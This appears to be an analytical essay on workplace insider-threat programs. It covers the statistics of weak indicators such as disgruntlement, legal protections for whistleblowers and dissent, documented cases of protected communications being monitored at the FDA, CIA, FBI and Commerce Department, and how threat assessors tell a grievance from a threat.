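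A small number of critics could raise the rate to 2%. Suppose that 250 of the 300 harmless disgruntled employees copy files at the ordinary rate of 0.5%, and the other 50 are the open critics. The overall rate reaches 2% if about 9.5% of the critics keep copies to document a concern. The employer then flags, on average, about five critics, one other harmless employee, and 0.57 offenders. The second indicator cuts false positives from 300 to six, but most of those six are people collecting evidence of a problem.

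Employers could measure how often harmless disgruntled staff copy files, and they should do so before buying software that monitors an employee's downloads more closely after a poor performance review. An insider-threat program that audited its closed cases would already have much of this information.

Signs that an employee is preparing an attack could be more useful than signs of resentment. Keeney and colleagues found that 27% of saboteurs had taken technical steps to set up their attack, such as installing backdoors or testing a logic bomb. If one harmless employee in 10,000 did anything similar, about 73% of the people flagged for it would be offenders. This indicator would never flag an employee who only criticizes management, but it would miss most attacks. Preparation may also be hard to detect. In 92% of the cases where saboteurs attacked through a compromised account, nobody had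 seen suspicious activity on the account before the first incident.

### When a weak indicator is still worth using

An indicator with a low positive predictive value may still be worth using. Doctors screen for rare diseases with tests whose positive results are usually wrong, because a second test is cheap and a missed disease can kill. Insider-risk programs can make a similar argument. An analyst with time to look at 300 employees will find 1.14 offenders on average by choosing disgruntled employees, compared with 0.3 by choosing at random. If looking means checking records the program already holds and then closing the file, the analyst gains something and does little harm to anyone.

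Follow-up can help the people flagged. Sullivan reported that some of the Defense Contract Management Agency's 292 reports led to support for employees who needed it, who then returned to full productivity. A harmless employee who gets help with a debt or a bullying manager is still a false positive for security purposes, but has benefited from being flagged. However, a manager or personnel officer could offer the same help without creating a security record, and an employee may be less willing to accept it from people who also investigate spies.

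The flags are worthwhile if the losses they prevent exceed the cost of the false ones. Suppose that following up on a real offender prevents the attack half the time. Flagging every disgruntled employee then prevents 0.57 attacks on average and produces about 300 false flags, so the program breaks even if the loss from an attack is about 526 times the cost of one false flag. For copying alone, the loss has to be about 20 times that cost. The costs in this table are invented to show the range.

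| Cost of one false flag | What the cost might represent | Break-even loss if flagging disgruntlement | Break-even loss if flagging copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | A brief check of existing records | $105,000 | $4,000 |
| $5,000 | A full inquiry, with lawyers and a review of email | $2.6 million | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | A good engineer resigns | $26 million | $1 million |

The defense manufacturer that lost more than $10 million to its system administrator could have justified a brief check on every disgruntled employee, and perhaps a full inquiry into each, but not driving them out. Most employers have less at stake and would find it hard to defend a full inquiry based on disgruntlement alone.

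Follow-up also becomes harder as flags accumulate. The federal government now runs continuous automated record checks on people with security clearances, and some of the alerts need further investigation. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the number of these cases awaiting work rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The alerts come from records rather than grievances, but an office with such a backlog has less time to look for an innocent explanation in each file, and employees may wait longer to be cleared.

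Very large losses make the calculation less helpful. If an insider could do $1 billion of damage, the employer could spend up to $1.9 million on each false flag for disgruntlement and still break even. But it would also break even on investigating people at random, at up to about $500,000 each. With that much at stake, even a bad measure seems worthwhile, so the employer needs to compare investigating disgruntled employees with other ways of spending the same money. For instance, requiring a second person to approve every large file transfer would protect against thieves whether or not they were disgruntled, and no one would have to judge employees' moods.

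The table also leaves out what an employer loses when critics stop talking. Flagging every disgruntled employee prevents 0.57 attacks on average in this example, and 50 of the people flagged are open critics. If fear of being flagged keeps one of them from warning about an accident as damaging as an attack, the employer is worse off than without the indicator.

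## Rules that protect lawful dissent, and cases in which programs caught it anyway

Several laws protect people who report wrongdoing or complain together about their work, so an employer can't simply weigh the harm of flagging its critics against the harm of an attack. Most of these laws forbid punishing such people but do much less to limit what an insider-risk program may read and whom it may tell. In 2014 the CIA obtained emails about whistleblowers' complaints through routine monitoring and briefed senior officials on the matter. Even the inspector general who raised concerns considered the monitoring lawful.

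### Executive Order 13587 and Directive 19

Executive Order 13587, which President Obama issued in 2011, required federal agencies to set up insider-threat programs and included a protection for whistleblowers. Under section 7(e), the bodies the order creates and the activities it directs "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures protected by the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, two other named statutes, or similar laws, regulations and policies.

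The rule is stricter than a ban on retaliation, because an agency would break it by setting an alert for every email to its inspector general, even if it never punished anyone. But the words "seek to" leave a large gap, because software that records all email will pick up protected reports without anyone seeking them. The order has no instructions for an analyst who finds one.

The clause also applies only to activities that the order directs. Agencies were looking for spies long before the 2011 order, and section 7(b) leaves the older orders on intelligence and security unchanged. An agency could therefore argue that its counterintelligence monitoring falls outside the clause, even if it covers the same mailboxes. An employee would have trouble contesting this in court, because under section 7(i) the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

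The order's clause does not protect dissent that discloses nothing illegal or dangerous, although officials were interested in employees' moods from the start. In a November 2010 memo, the government's counterintelligence office asked agencies whether they used a psychiatrist or sociologist to measure "despondence and grumpiness as a means to gauge waning trustworthiness." *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*, a 2014 press report, quotes the memo.

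Obama added a ban on retaliation a year later. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-19* (2012) covers people in intelligence agencies, whom Congress had left out of the 1989 act, and people elsewhere in the executive branch who are eligible for access to classified information. It forbids intelligence agencies to use personnel actions to retaliate against employees for protected disclosures, and forbids any executive agency to use someone's security clearance to do so.

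The directive defines "personnel action" broadly, covering demotions, performance evaluations and orders to undergo a psychiatric examination. Several of these are also insider-threat indicators, so a reprisal can make a whistleblower look like a greater risk. If an inspector general later finds that a poor rating was a reprisal, the directive provides remedies including reinstatement and back pay, but doesn't mention correcting the insider-threat program's records.

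It doesn't mention monitoring either. The list of personnel actions doesn't include opening an inquiry, reading someone's email or raising a risk score. The list ends with any other significant change in working conditions, but secret monitoring would be hard to fit under that heading because the employee notices no change.

A protected disclosure has to go to an approved recipient, such as a supervisor in the employee's direct chain of command, the head of the agency or an inspector general. The employee must reasonably believe that it shows lawbreaking, or something as serious as gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An analyst who tells her supervisor that a policy is foolish doesn't meet these requirements, nor does one who gives a colleague good evidence of a crime. Aftergood (2012), in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence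 Community Whistleblowers*, noted that the directive doesn't authorize anyone to give classified information to the press or the public.

Enforcement depends on inspectors general. An employee who loses her case within her own agency may request a panel of three inspectors general, but the intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene it. The panel can only make recommendations, which the agency's head must "carefully consider." Employees also cannot appeal a secret inquiry they never learn about.

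Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law since the 1980s, told the Senate that the directive provided "certain limited protections" and was weaker than the provisions he had written for Congress (Grassley 2014, *Whistleblower Protections*). Some of what he wanted became law on July 7, 2014, when Obama signed an intelligence authorization act that prohibits retaliation.

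### Labor law and data-protection law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection," whether or not they have a union or are reporting wrongdoing. Employers may not interfere with that right, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, has long treated spying on such activity as interference.

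In 1962 the Supreme Court held that section 7 protected seven workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, breaking a company rule against leaving without permission. Their conduct would match two entries on a modern indicator list, unauthorized absence and conflict with management.

Section 7 doesn't cover supervisors or independent contractors, and government employees come under separate laws. It usually doesn't protect an employee who pursues only her own complaint. It also may not protect a group that objects to what the company does to outsiders, because the right is mainly about employees' own working conditions. A team that complains about its pay is therefore more likely to be protected than one that complains about the safety of the product.

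The table applies both sets of rules to the engineer who objected to the chemical plant's relief valves.

| What she does | Under Directive 19, if she worked for an intelligence agency | Under section 7, as a private employee who isn't a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Shows her manager test results suggesting that the valves could kill someone | Protected | Protected if she speaks with or for coworkers about a danger to them |
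| Complains alone about her own bonus | Not protected | Usually not protected |
| Joins three coworkers in asking for higher pay | Not protected | Protected |
| Tells colleagues over lunch that the plant should close because it pollutes a river | Not protected | Probably not protected |

Other laws fill some of these gaps. Federal workplace-safety law, for example, protects an individual who files a safety complaint. But an analyst can't tell from an alert alone whether any of these rules protects the engineer. That depends on whom she told, what evidence she had and whether she was speaking for anyone else, and a risk score usually leaves out those facts.

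European law instead restricts what an employer does with information, whatever the employee said. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. If an employee reports a bullying manager to human resources so that someone will deal with him, and the employer then feeds her complaint into a risk score, the employer would have to justify that new use.

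The rule offers less protection if an employer names security as one of its purposes from the beginning and tells its staff. The employer would still have to show that it needs the data, because Article 5 also limits collection to what the purpose requires. It might struggle to justify recording, for example, which employees complained about the canteen.

Regulators have fined companies heavily for misusing employee data. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings et al., 2026) reviews several cases. In Nuremberg, managers at the clothing chain H&M kept notes on employees' health, time off and family problems. The practice came to light when the files became visible to the whole company on a network drive, and a German regulator fined H&M €35.3 million. In 2023, the French regulator fined an Amazon subsidiary €32 million for tracking how fast warehouse workers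 worked through their handheld scanners, which Amazon hadn't designed for surveillance.

Neither company was looking for insider threats or dissenters, but H&M's files held much the same kind of information that the trade group INSA wants software to find, such as an illness in the family. An employer in Europe that bought such software for security reasons would take a serious legal risk.

The United States has no general law of this kind for the workplace. Gelman and colleagues describe a patchwork of state laws, many on narrow subjects such as biometric data or access to employees' personal accounts. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Maine's 2026 act goes further, requiring employers to disclose what kind of monitoring they do and why, and to mention it to people who interview for a job. It also restricts monitoring in employees'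 homes and lets the state fine employers that break the rules.

Notice laws let employees choose a safer way to raise a concern, such as on a phone the company doesn't control, but they don't stop the employer from reading a complaint typed on a company laptop. Gelman and colleagues suggest that employees who know about monitoring may make fewer careless mistakes, while malicious insiders may switch to other channels. Whistleblowers may also switch channels or decide to say nothing.

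Gelman and colleagues recommend limiting the software's indicators to behavior at work, and excluding personality traits, personal activities and behavior unrelated to technical evidence. This would remove many of the indicators that flag dissenters. An angry speech at a staff meeting would no longer count unless it came with technical evidence, such as an unusual download. But in the same paper they list resentment toward the organization as a characteristic of intentional insiders, and want detection tools to include psychological indicators. Because resentment is a feeling rather than a personality trait, a vendor could score employees on it and still claim to follow the advice.

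### Protected emails at the FDA and the CIA

Insider-risk programs are secret, so the public usually learns that one has wrongly flagged lawful dissent only if an insider objects and someone outside presses for documents. The known cases show that this happens, but not how often.

One of the clearest cases of excessive collection was at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which monitored the computers of several whistleblowers on its staff. The agency said it was looking for the source of a leak of confidential information about medical devices. It allowed employees to check personal email at work, and according to Senator Chuck Grassley, the monitoring captured the passwords to their personal accounts. It also captured their messages to lawyers, to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints. Even if the FDA had good reason to suspect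 a leak, it could have looked for the source without collecting the employees' legal advice.

The CIA case is better documented. On March 19, 2014, CIA security staff told Charles McCullough, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, about an inquiry that began with routine counterintelligence monitoring of government computers. During the inquiry, the CIA had obtained emails between congressional staff and McCullough's head of whistleblowing, Daniel Meyer. Most of the emails were about complaints that whistleblowers had made or were preparing.

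CIA security then wrote a report that included excerpts from the emails. According to McCullough, quoted in Sharyl Attkisson's *CIA intercepted Congressional emails about whistleblowers in 2014* (2018), the report went to the head of the CIA's Office of Security and the chief of its Counterintelligence Center. They briefed the deputy director, the deputy executive director, and the chiefs of staff to the director and deputy director. At least six senior people therefore learned of emails about complaints from inside the intelligence agencies, some possibly about the CIA.

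McCullough notified the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees on March 28 and March 31. He told them the monitoring was "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence purposes. He also doubted that congressional staff had understood that the CIA might read their messages to Meyer, and he warned of a chilling effect, in which employees stop reporting wrongdoing for fear of exposure.

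These facts are not seriously disputed. ICIG's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (2018), a release from the office McCullough had led, confirms that routine CIA monitoring had picked up whistleblower communications. The CIA also described the monitoring as routine, The Washington Times (2018) reported. People disagree about whether the monitoring was legal and whether it was wise.

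McCullough's view that the monitoring was legal carries some weight, since the CIA had read his own office's email and he had reason to object. Just Security notes that he cited no statute, and argues that the monitoring was probably illegal under a law that cuts off the pay of officials who prevent federal employees from contacting Congress. But by Just Security's own dates, that law took effect nine months after McCullough's notifications, and the CIA read the emails without stopping anyone from sending them.

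The objection to sharing the excerpts is much stronger. A counterintelligence analyst may need to read an email to decide whether it contains secrets that the recipient shouldn't have. Once the analyst sees that it is a message from the whistleblowing office to Congress, there is rarely a good reason to send excerpts up the agency's chain of command. For such cases, Grassley proposed keeping whistleblower communications separate, limiting access to a few people, and never sending a disclosure back to the official it accuses. The first two safeguards would have been easy to apply to Meyer's messages because everyone involved knew his office.

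Exempting his mailbox from monitoring altogether would have been riskier, because a spy who knew about the exemption could use it to send documents out. Letting a small team outside the CIA's management read the flagged messages would keep the check on spies without telling the agency's leaders who had complained.

In February 2014, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that he wanted a system for monitoring cleared employees' electronic behavior "on the job as well as off the job." A senior intelligence official later said there were no plans to monitor employees after hours on nongovernment computers. In June, Senators Wyden and Grassley (2014), one from each party, wrote to ask Clapper how the monitoring would affect Congress and whistleblowers. They accepted that closer monitoring of some clearance holders might be appropriate.

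Clapper replied on July 25 that if the people who monitored employees came across a protected disclosure, there was "no intention" of telling the agency's leaders about it as part of an insider-threat program. Attkisson and a columnist in The Hill both see the CIA briefings as evidence that this assurance was false. It may have been literally true, because Clapper was describing his intentions for insider-threat programs, and the CIA had used counterintelligence monitoring.

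But according to the inspector general's release, McCullough's notifications had alerted the Director of National Intelligence and Congress. Clapper's office had therefore been told, about four months before he wrote, that excerpts from whistleblower emails had gone to agency leaders. An employee who read his letter would have badly misjudged how safe it was to email Meyer. The letter did admit that some safeguards were still being developed, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

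The public learned the details only in November 2018. Grassley had asked for declassification in his *Letter to John O. Brennan, Director of Central Intelligence Agency* (April 14, 2014), and he blamed Clapper and Brennan for the delay. A new inspector general, Michael Atkinson, released the documents within weeks of another request. He said he shared the legal and policy concerns and promised to work on protecting the confidentiality of whistleblowers' messages.

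Other parts of the story remain allegations. In 2014, The National Memo's *After CIA Gets Secret Whistleblower Email, Congress Worries About More Spying* reported, citing anonymous sources, that an official named Buckley had somehow obtained an email from Meyer to Grassley's office and had raised the matter with McCullough. McCullough said in his notification, as quoted, only that CIA security had contacted him. Just Security reports that Meyer lost his job in March 2018, months after filing his own whistleblower complaint, and presents this as the end of a long campaign against him. The timing alone doesn't connect the dismissal to the emails, which came four years earlier, though Just Security may be right.

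### The FBI and "registered" whistleblowers

Two weeks after CIA security contacted McCullough, the FBI briefed Senate staff on its insider-threat program. The FBI and the staff gave very different accounts of the briefing.

In December 2013, Grassley asked the FBI for its insider-threat training materials to see whether they distinguished whistleblowers from threats. The head of the program met on April 4, 2014, with staff from the offices of Grassley and Patrick Leahy, the Democratic chairman of the Judiciary Committee. Six days later, Grassley told the Senate that the official had told them not to worry, because whistleblowers had to "register" to be protected and the program would know to avoid them. The FBI team walked out about ten minutes into the meeting, when the staff asked for more detail.

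The FBI (2014) blamed the staffers in its own log of the meeting. It wrote that they had asked for a briefing on insider threats but "badgered exclusively for statements regarding whistleblowing," and that their bad faith left the meeting with no purpose. The word "register" doesn't appear in the log. According to the log, an FBI official said that, as far as he knew, the bureau suspends any insider-threat investigation of a whistleblower. The entry appears to date from May, after Grassley had publicly criticized the bureau, so its writer had a reason to defend the walkout.

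Grassley complained in his speech that the FBI hadn't brought the training materials to the briefing, but FBI records show that the bureau had sent him a letter, dated December 31, with the two videos he had requested by name. He had also requested any other materials, and the bureau enclosed none.

An FBI spokesman later denied any plan to register whistleblowers and called the episode a misunderstanding, according to *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*. He said the bureau had a whistleblower protection office and training for employees. Grassley told the same reporter that a register would "clearly put a target on their backs." Meyer, whose emails the CIA had already read, was telling intelligence employees that they could come to him anonymously through third parties.

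The missing word matters less than it seems, because even if the FBI's log is accurate and the bureau does suspend these investigations, the insider-threat program can do so only if it knows who the whistleblowers are. An employee who went to the inspector general in confidence would benefit only if she gave up her confidentiality or the inspector general told the program about her. A rule that exempts whistleblowers by name therefore needs something like a register, whatever the FBI calls it. A rule that exempts messages would avoid this, because an analyst can set aside emails to the inspector general without keeping a list of the senders.

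Officials responsible for the program couldn't or wouldn't explain to Congress how it protected whistleblowers, but neither account shows that the FBI had investigated one as an insider threat. The failure to explain was especially awkward at the FBI because Directive 19 excludes the bureau from its ban on reprisals through personnel actions. The directive instead gave the attorney general 180 days to deliver a report assessing the FBI's separate whistleblower rules. Grassley told the Senate that the report still hadn't appeared after 18 months.

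### The Commerce Department's threat unit

The FDA and the CIA monitored people who had access to their systems. A Commerce Department security unit also monitored members of the public.

The Commerce Department set up the Investigations and Threat Management Service under President George W. Bush to provide security for the secretary of commerce. Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says* reports that the unit soon began taking on law-enforcement work. In a letter to the department, Grassley (2021) wrote that the unit's stated purpose was to protect the secretary and critical assets, including the headquarters building.

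The main account of the unit's actions is *Abuse and Misconduct at the Commerce Department*, a report that Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published on July 13, 2021. According to the report, the unit opened cases on people who had written letters and watched people who criticized the census. A threatening letter to a cabinet secretary deserves a security check, and false rumors can do real damage to a census by persuading people not to answer. But someone who only complains about how the government counts people isn't threatening the secretary or the building.

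The more serious allegations concern the department's own employees. The staff report describes unauthorized investigations based on race, and whistleblowers told the committee that the unit habitually targeted people of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Fact Sheet Revealing Misconduct at the Commerce Department* also alleges reprisals against employees and traces the alleged misconduct to the mid-2000s.

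Much of this rests on the testimony of more than two dozen whistleblowers. They are unlikely to all be mistaken about the same office, though some may have had disputes with it. The report is also unlikely to be partisan, since it criticizes the unit's conduct under presidents of both parties. But the senators' staff could not test the allegations as a court would, and the claims about racial motives are harder to prove than that a case file exists.

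According to the Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021), the department's inspector general delivered a report on alleged misconduct and abuse of authority on March 2, 2021. The department commissioned a broader review of the unit in April, completed it in September and decided to close the unit.

The failure was in the limits on the unit's mission. Better rules on handling email wouldn't have prevented it, because the unit should never have opened many of the files. A letter writer has no access to the department's networks or secrets, so she can't be an insider under any of the usual definitions. The case also shows a weakness in whistleblower clauses such as the one in Executive Order 13587. A citizen who complains about the census isn't making a protected disclosure, so an agency could obey the clause and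 still keep a file on her.

### An allegation from 2026

An allegation against the CIA resembles the 2014 case, but there is much less evidence for it. On May 13, 2026, James Erdman III, a CIA operations officer, testified at a Senate hearing on whistleblowers and the COVID-19 pandemic. He said the CIA had illegally monitored the computer and phone use of people in the Director's Initiative Group, a team under the Director of National Intelligence, including their contact with whistleblowers. Grassley (2026) quotes the testimony in a June 2 letter to Christopher Fox, the current inspector general for the intelligence agencies.

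Grassley quotes the CIA as responding publicly that Erdman was "not appearing as a whistleblower." This might affect his legal protection, but it has no bearing on whether the CIA monitored the group. Grassley asked Fox to review the allegation and reply by June 16.

In 2014, the CIA told the inspector general that it had the emails. In Erdman's case, the documented facts are that he made the accusation, the CIA questioned his status and Grassley asked for a review. The claims that the monitoring took place and that it was illegal are still allegations. If members of the group were using CIA computers, routine monitoring could have recorded their messages without anyone targeting them, just as it recorded Meyer's. Fox would need to find out why the CIA collected the messages, if it did, and who read them.

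## How assessors try to tell a grievance from a threat

An alert rarely shows whether the law protects an employee's complaint, so many organizations have a threat assessment team establish the facts and judge whether a resentful employee is heading toward a harmful act. The team's methods come mainly from violence prevention, where they work better than a checklist of indicators. They are less useful against leaks and theft, because an employee who plans to leak documents may act the same way as one who wants to back up a complaint.

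### Who sits on the team and what it asks

CISA's *Assessing Insider Threats*, a web page for employers, includes the usual security, personnel, legal and technical staff in an assessment, along with people from operations and, in some cases, the police. It also includes the employee's supervisor and coworkers, which is awkward if the supervisor is a party to the dispute.

The team first screens the report. If it finds no cause for concern, managers follow up with the employee about the underlying problem, and the matter is no longer treated as a risk. A complaint about a lost bonus should therefore go no further than this screening. If the team does find cause for concern, it makes a full assessment, chooses a response and keeps checking whether that response works. Any immediate danger to someone's safety is reported straight to security or the police.

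For a full assessment, the team may gather personnel records, police and mental health reports, and interviews with the employee and anyone who feels threatened. It then asks five main questions:

- Intent: has the person said or written that they want to hurt someone or damage something?
- Preparation: have they bought a weapon, for example, or tested a password that should no longer work?
- Capability: do they have the skill and access to do it?
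- Fixation: has one person or one wrong crowded out everything else in their life?
- Escalation: are they moving toward a harmful act, and how quickly?

The engineer who wants her chemical plant to replace its relief valves has shown no intent to do harm and made no preparations. She knows the plant well enough to do harm, but so do her colleagues. A team is most likely to go wrong on the last two questions, fixation and escalation. She has brought up the valves at every meeting for a year, which could be mistaken for fixation. She has also taken her complaint from her manager to the head of safety and then to the regulator, each step bringing her closer to someone who could fix the valves. Most people would call that escalating, but it has not brought her any closer to harming anyone.

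### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Meloy, White and Hart (2013), in *Workplace Assessment of Targeted Violence Risk*, explain that many people who make threats at work do not intend to carry them out. Someone who says "I could just kill my boss!" is usually venting frustration. Others threaten people to manipulate them or get attention. Large organizations that routinely assess such cases most often find that the person does not intend to kill, although they may have other serious problems.

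People can also be dangerous without having made a threat. In the sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, only a fifth of the insiders made a direct threat beforehand. An employer that waits for a direct threat will miss most saboteurs, but if it treats every angry remark as evidence of a plan, it will spend much of its time on people who are angry but don't intend any harm.

CISA wants teams to investigate everyone who makes a threat and decide whether it was a real statement of intent, a slip that reveals violent thoughts, or just an inappropriate remark. This is sensible, since the words alone seldom show which it was, and someone can die if a team misses a real threat. But investigating every threat covers far fewer employees than investigating every complaint would. A complaint can also mention death without being a threat, as when an engineer warns that faulty valves will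 get someone killed because she wants to prevent it.

CISA draws a similar line when it lists resentment "with plans of retribution" as a warning sign. This is much narrower than disgruntlement, because investigators can look for the parts of a plan, such as a target, a method and a date. But people can disagree about what counts as retribution. If the engineer tells a friend that she is sending her test results to the regulator and that her manager will be sorry, she has a plan, and her manager may well see it as revenge. The entry works only if it is limited to acts that are themselves harmful or illegal, which would exclude a report to a regulator.

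### How structured professional judgment works

Most modern threat assessment uses structured professional judgment, in which trained assessors rate a fixed set of factors and then decide for themselves whether the risk is, for example, low, medium or high. They can change that rating as they learn more. The method is a compromise between relying on an expert's impressions and using a formula that turns the ratings into a score. *Structured Professional Judgment Tools* (2020), a paper from the Pentagon research center PERSEREC, recommends it to insider-threat programs. Elsewhere, PERSEREC calls structured judgment the "current gold standard" for assessing the risk of workplace violence.

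The WAVR-21, the tool that Meloy and colleagues describe, is one that its developers made specifically for workplaces. It has 21 items, and the assessor marks each as absent, present or prominent and notes any recent change. The first five are red flags:

1. A motive for violence
2. Homicidal ideas, violent fantasies or preoccupation
3. Violent intentions and expressed threats
4. Skill with weapons and access to them
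5. Planning and preparation for an attack

Most of the other items cover the person's history, state of mind and circumstances, including job problems, anger, paranoia and isolation. The assessor considers how the items affect one another. For example, a jealous husband fixated on his wife at her workplace is more worrying if he also owns a gun.

The assessor doesn't add up the items, which matters a lot for an angry employee who isn't dangerous. Suppose the engineer's manager describes her as angry, entitled, stressed, isolated and in trouble at work, so she matches five items. A quiet colleague with a motive, a gun, a stated intention to kill and a plan matches four. A simple count would rank the engineer higher, but any competent assessor would worry about the colleague.

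One item covers what makes violence less likely, and another covers how the organization or the situation contributes to the risk. Meloy and colleagues included them to correct the common errors of predicting too much violence and blaming people's personalities for things their circumstances explain.

As PERSEREC puts it, structured judgment tools "will not overcome incomplete or inaccurate data." If the file describes the engineer as hostile to management but leaves out the failed valve tests, an assessor can follow the method correctly and still misunderstand why she is angry.

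### Whether assessors agree and whether they are right

Assessors need to agree reasonably well, or the result depends on who gets the file. Meloy and colleagues tested agreement on 12 real workplace cases, with names and any earlier opinions about risk removed. Eleven people with one day's training, including police officers, psychologists and personnel staff, rated the cases. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and about 0 if their ratings of the same case are no more alike than their ratings of different cases.

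Agreement was 0.58 on the risk of violence and 0.57 on the risk of serious physical harm. Meloy and colleagues count anything from 0.40 to 0.75 as fair to good, but at this level two assessors could still easily put the same employee in different categories. The five psychologists agreed more closely, at about 0.65 on both questions. This is encouraging for employers who can call in a psychologist, though the sample is very small.

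Agreement was poor on eight of the 21 items. Meloy and colleagues think the 12 cases varied too little on those items for a fair test, and they may be right. Meloy and one colleague, White, earn money from sales of the tool, so an independent test with more cases would be useful.

There is more research on tools for assessing violent extremism. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six tools, five of which use structured judgment. Assessors in research settings agreed well, with kappas between 0.76 and 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But only two studies measured agreement in the field, where assessors have less time and messier files, and one of them found kappas as low as 0.47.

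The quality of the files may explain part of the difference. Duits and Kempes (2023), in *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, found good to excellent agreement overall in 30 cases of convicted Dutch terrorists, although six indicators had low reliability. Their researchers worked from extensive court files. A company assessing an employee after a coworker's tip will usually have a much thinner file, so more of the assessment will be guesswork.

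Assessors can also agree and be wrong. Meloy and colleagues gave their raters no information on how the 12 cases ended, so their study didn't test accuracy. They cite clinical research in which structured assessments predicted violence better than unstructured opinions did. Scores on one extremism tool, the TRAP-18, had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with what people had done, but the results varied widely between studies. None of the 20 studies assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent.

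It is also unclear how much experience helps. In *Assessing Threats of Violence*, Geurts, Granhag and colleagues gave three invented cases to 44 threat assessment professionals, 44 students and 45 other members of the public. Participants rated 57 pieces of information by how much each raised or lowered the risk of violence, and the three groups gave very similar ratings. Their estimates of the overall risk also didn't differ significantly in the workplace case, which was about a man whose job was insecure.

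The professionals did agree with one another more. On a nine-point scale, their ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 1.48 for the students and 1.75 for the public. Some of the gap with the public may be due to carelessness, since those participants were paid 30 cents for a survey that took about half an hour, so the students are a better comparison.

All three groups gave their highest risk ratings to spoken or written threats. If Meloy and colleagues are right that threats predict violence poorly, even experienced assessors may be too alarmed by them. An employee who loses his temper and says something stupid could suffer for it more than he should.

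When Geurts and colleagues let participants request more information, the professionals' clearest advantage was that they asked more often for facts that research has linked to violence. This skill could help a dissenter a great deal, because an assessor who reads that the engineer is furious with her manager and asks what they argued about will soon learn about the valves.

### From violence to leaks and theft

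Almost all of this evidence concerns violence, which is only part of an insider-risk program's work. Allen and colleagues say that threat assessment teams and insider-threat teams refer cases to each other. An insider-threat team that sees worrying activity on a network may ask threat assessors to look into it, and threat assessors may ask for closer monitoring of someone who could answer a grievance with a cyberattack. An employee could therefore convince threat assessors that he isn't violent and still have his network activity monitored.

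Assessors can ask about intent, preparation and capability in theft cases too, but many of the warning signs of violence don't apply. The research chemist who took thousands of his employer's documents had accepted a job elsewhere and may not have been angry. An assessor using a tool designed for violence would have found little wrong, because the chemist had made no threats, had no weapons and wasn't fixated on an enemy. Ana Montes kept her opinions to herself while she spied for Cuba. A team that treats a pleasant manner as a sign of safety will miss people like these.

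Preparation is also harder to interpret when assessors suspect a leak rather than a shooting. Someone who plans a shooting may buy a gun or study a building's exits. This is good evidence of a threat because few harmless people do the same things, and a safety complaint gives no one a reason to do them. Preparation is much weaker evidence that someone plans to leak documents, because an employee who wants to prove that a safety complaint is true also has to find and copy them.

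Some tools deal specifically with insiders. *Risk Assessment for Insider Threat* describes a structured tool for decisions about people whose trustworthiness is in question, with indicators for espionage, sabotage, unauthorized disclosure and violent extremism. Like the tools for assessing the risk of violence, it is meant to support an assessor's judgment, not replace it.

Shaw and a colleague have turned the critical path into two tools, according to CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*. One takes about two hours per case and the other about 20 minutes. Their scores correlate closely, so the shorter tool is a fair substitute for the longer one, and CREST reports good agreement between assessors who use the longer one. Neither finding shows that the tools can identify thieves and leakers, and the method still needs full testing against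 confirmed insiders and suitable comparison groups.

### One researcher, read two ways

Much depends on the questions an assessor starts with. In an invented case, a researcher at a company that makes software for reading chest X-rays says at a meeting that the next version misses too many early tumors and shouldn't be released yet. Her manager, who has promised a release date, disagrees.

An employee files a formal concern accusing her manager of leaving the worst test results out of his summary. She then asks the records office for the complete results, including some from another team, and the office gives her access. At nine that evening, she copies 300 files to her work laptop. The next morning, her manager reports her to the insider-risk program as disgruntled.

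One assessor works from a list of indicators. Another asks only which security rules she broke and what harm she planned.

| What happened | Read from an indicator list | Read for broken rules and planned harm |
|---|---|---|
| She objected to the release | A position against company policy; conflict with a manager | No rule broken and no harm planned |
| She filed a formal concern | A complaint on file | No rule broken; she used the company's own procedure |
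| She asked for another team's results | Interest in information outside her own project | No rule broken; she asked openly and the office agreed |
| She saved 300 files at night | A large download outside working hours | Unclear |
| Her manager reported her | Others see her as disgruntled | Not something she did |

The first assessor sees a match in every row. Together, the matches seem to show that a resentful employee fell out with her manager, started looking at other people's work and then took a large number of files. Thefts sometimes happen this way, so an analyst who closed the case without looking further would be careless.

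The second assessor is left with one row out of five. The meeting, the formal concern and the request for records were all lawful and open. A thief would have had good reason to avoid all three, because they drew her manager's attention to her just before she copied the files. This counts in her favor, but not decisively, since people angry enough to leak don't always plan carefully.

Neither assessor can tell from the log why she copied the files. She may want to keep evidence in case someone deletes it, give the files to a journalist, take them to a competitor, or simply work offline. The copying is worth checking, but her anger doesn't make a malicious motive more likely, because the resentful employees who copy files may include more critics keeping evidence than thieves.

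Whether she broke a rule doesn't settle it either. If the company lets researchers keep test results on their laptops, she broke no rule, but a thief at the same stage would have broken none. If the company forbids it, she broke a rule, but that doesn't show she meant harm. The assessor should also check what her colleagues do. If half the department keeps results on laptops and the company has never objected, a violation that comes to light only after she files a concern is better evidence that she is under scrutiny than that she is dangerous.

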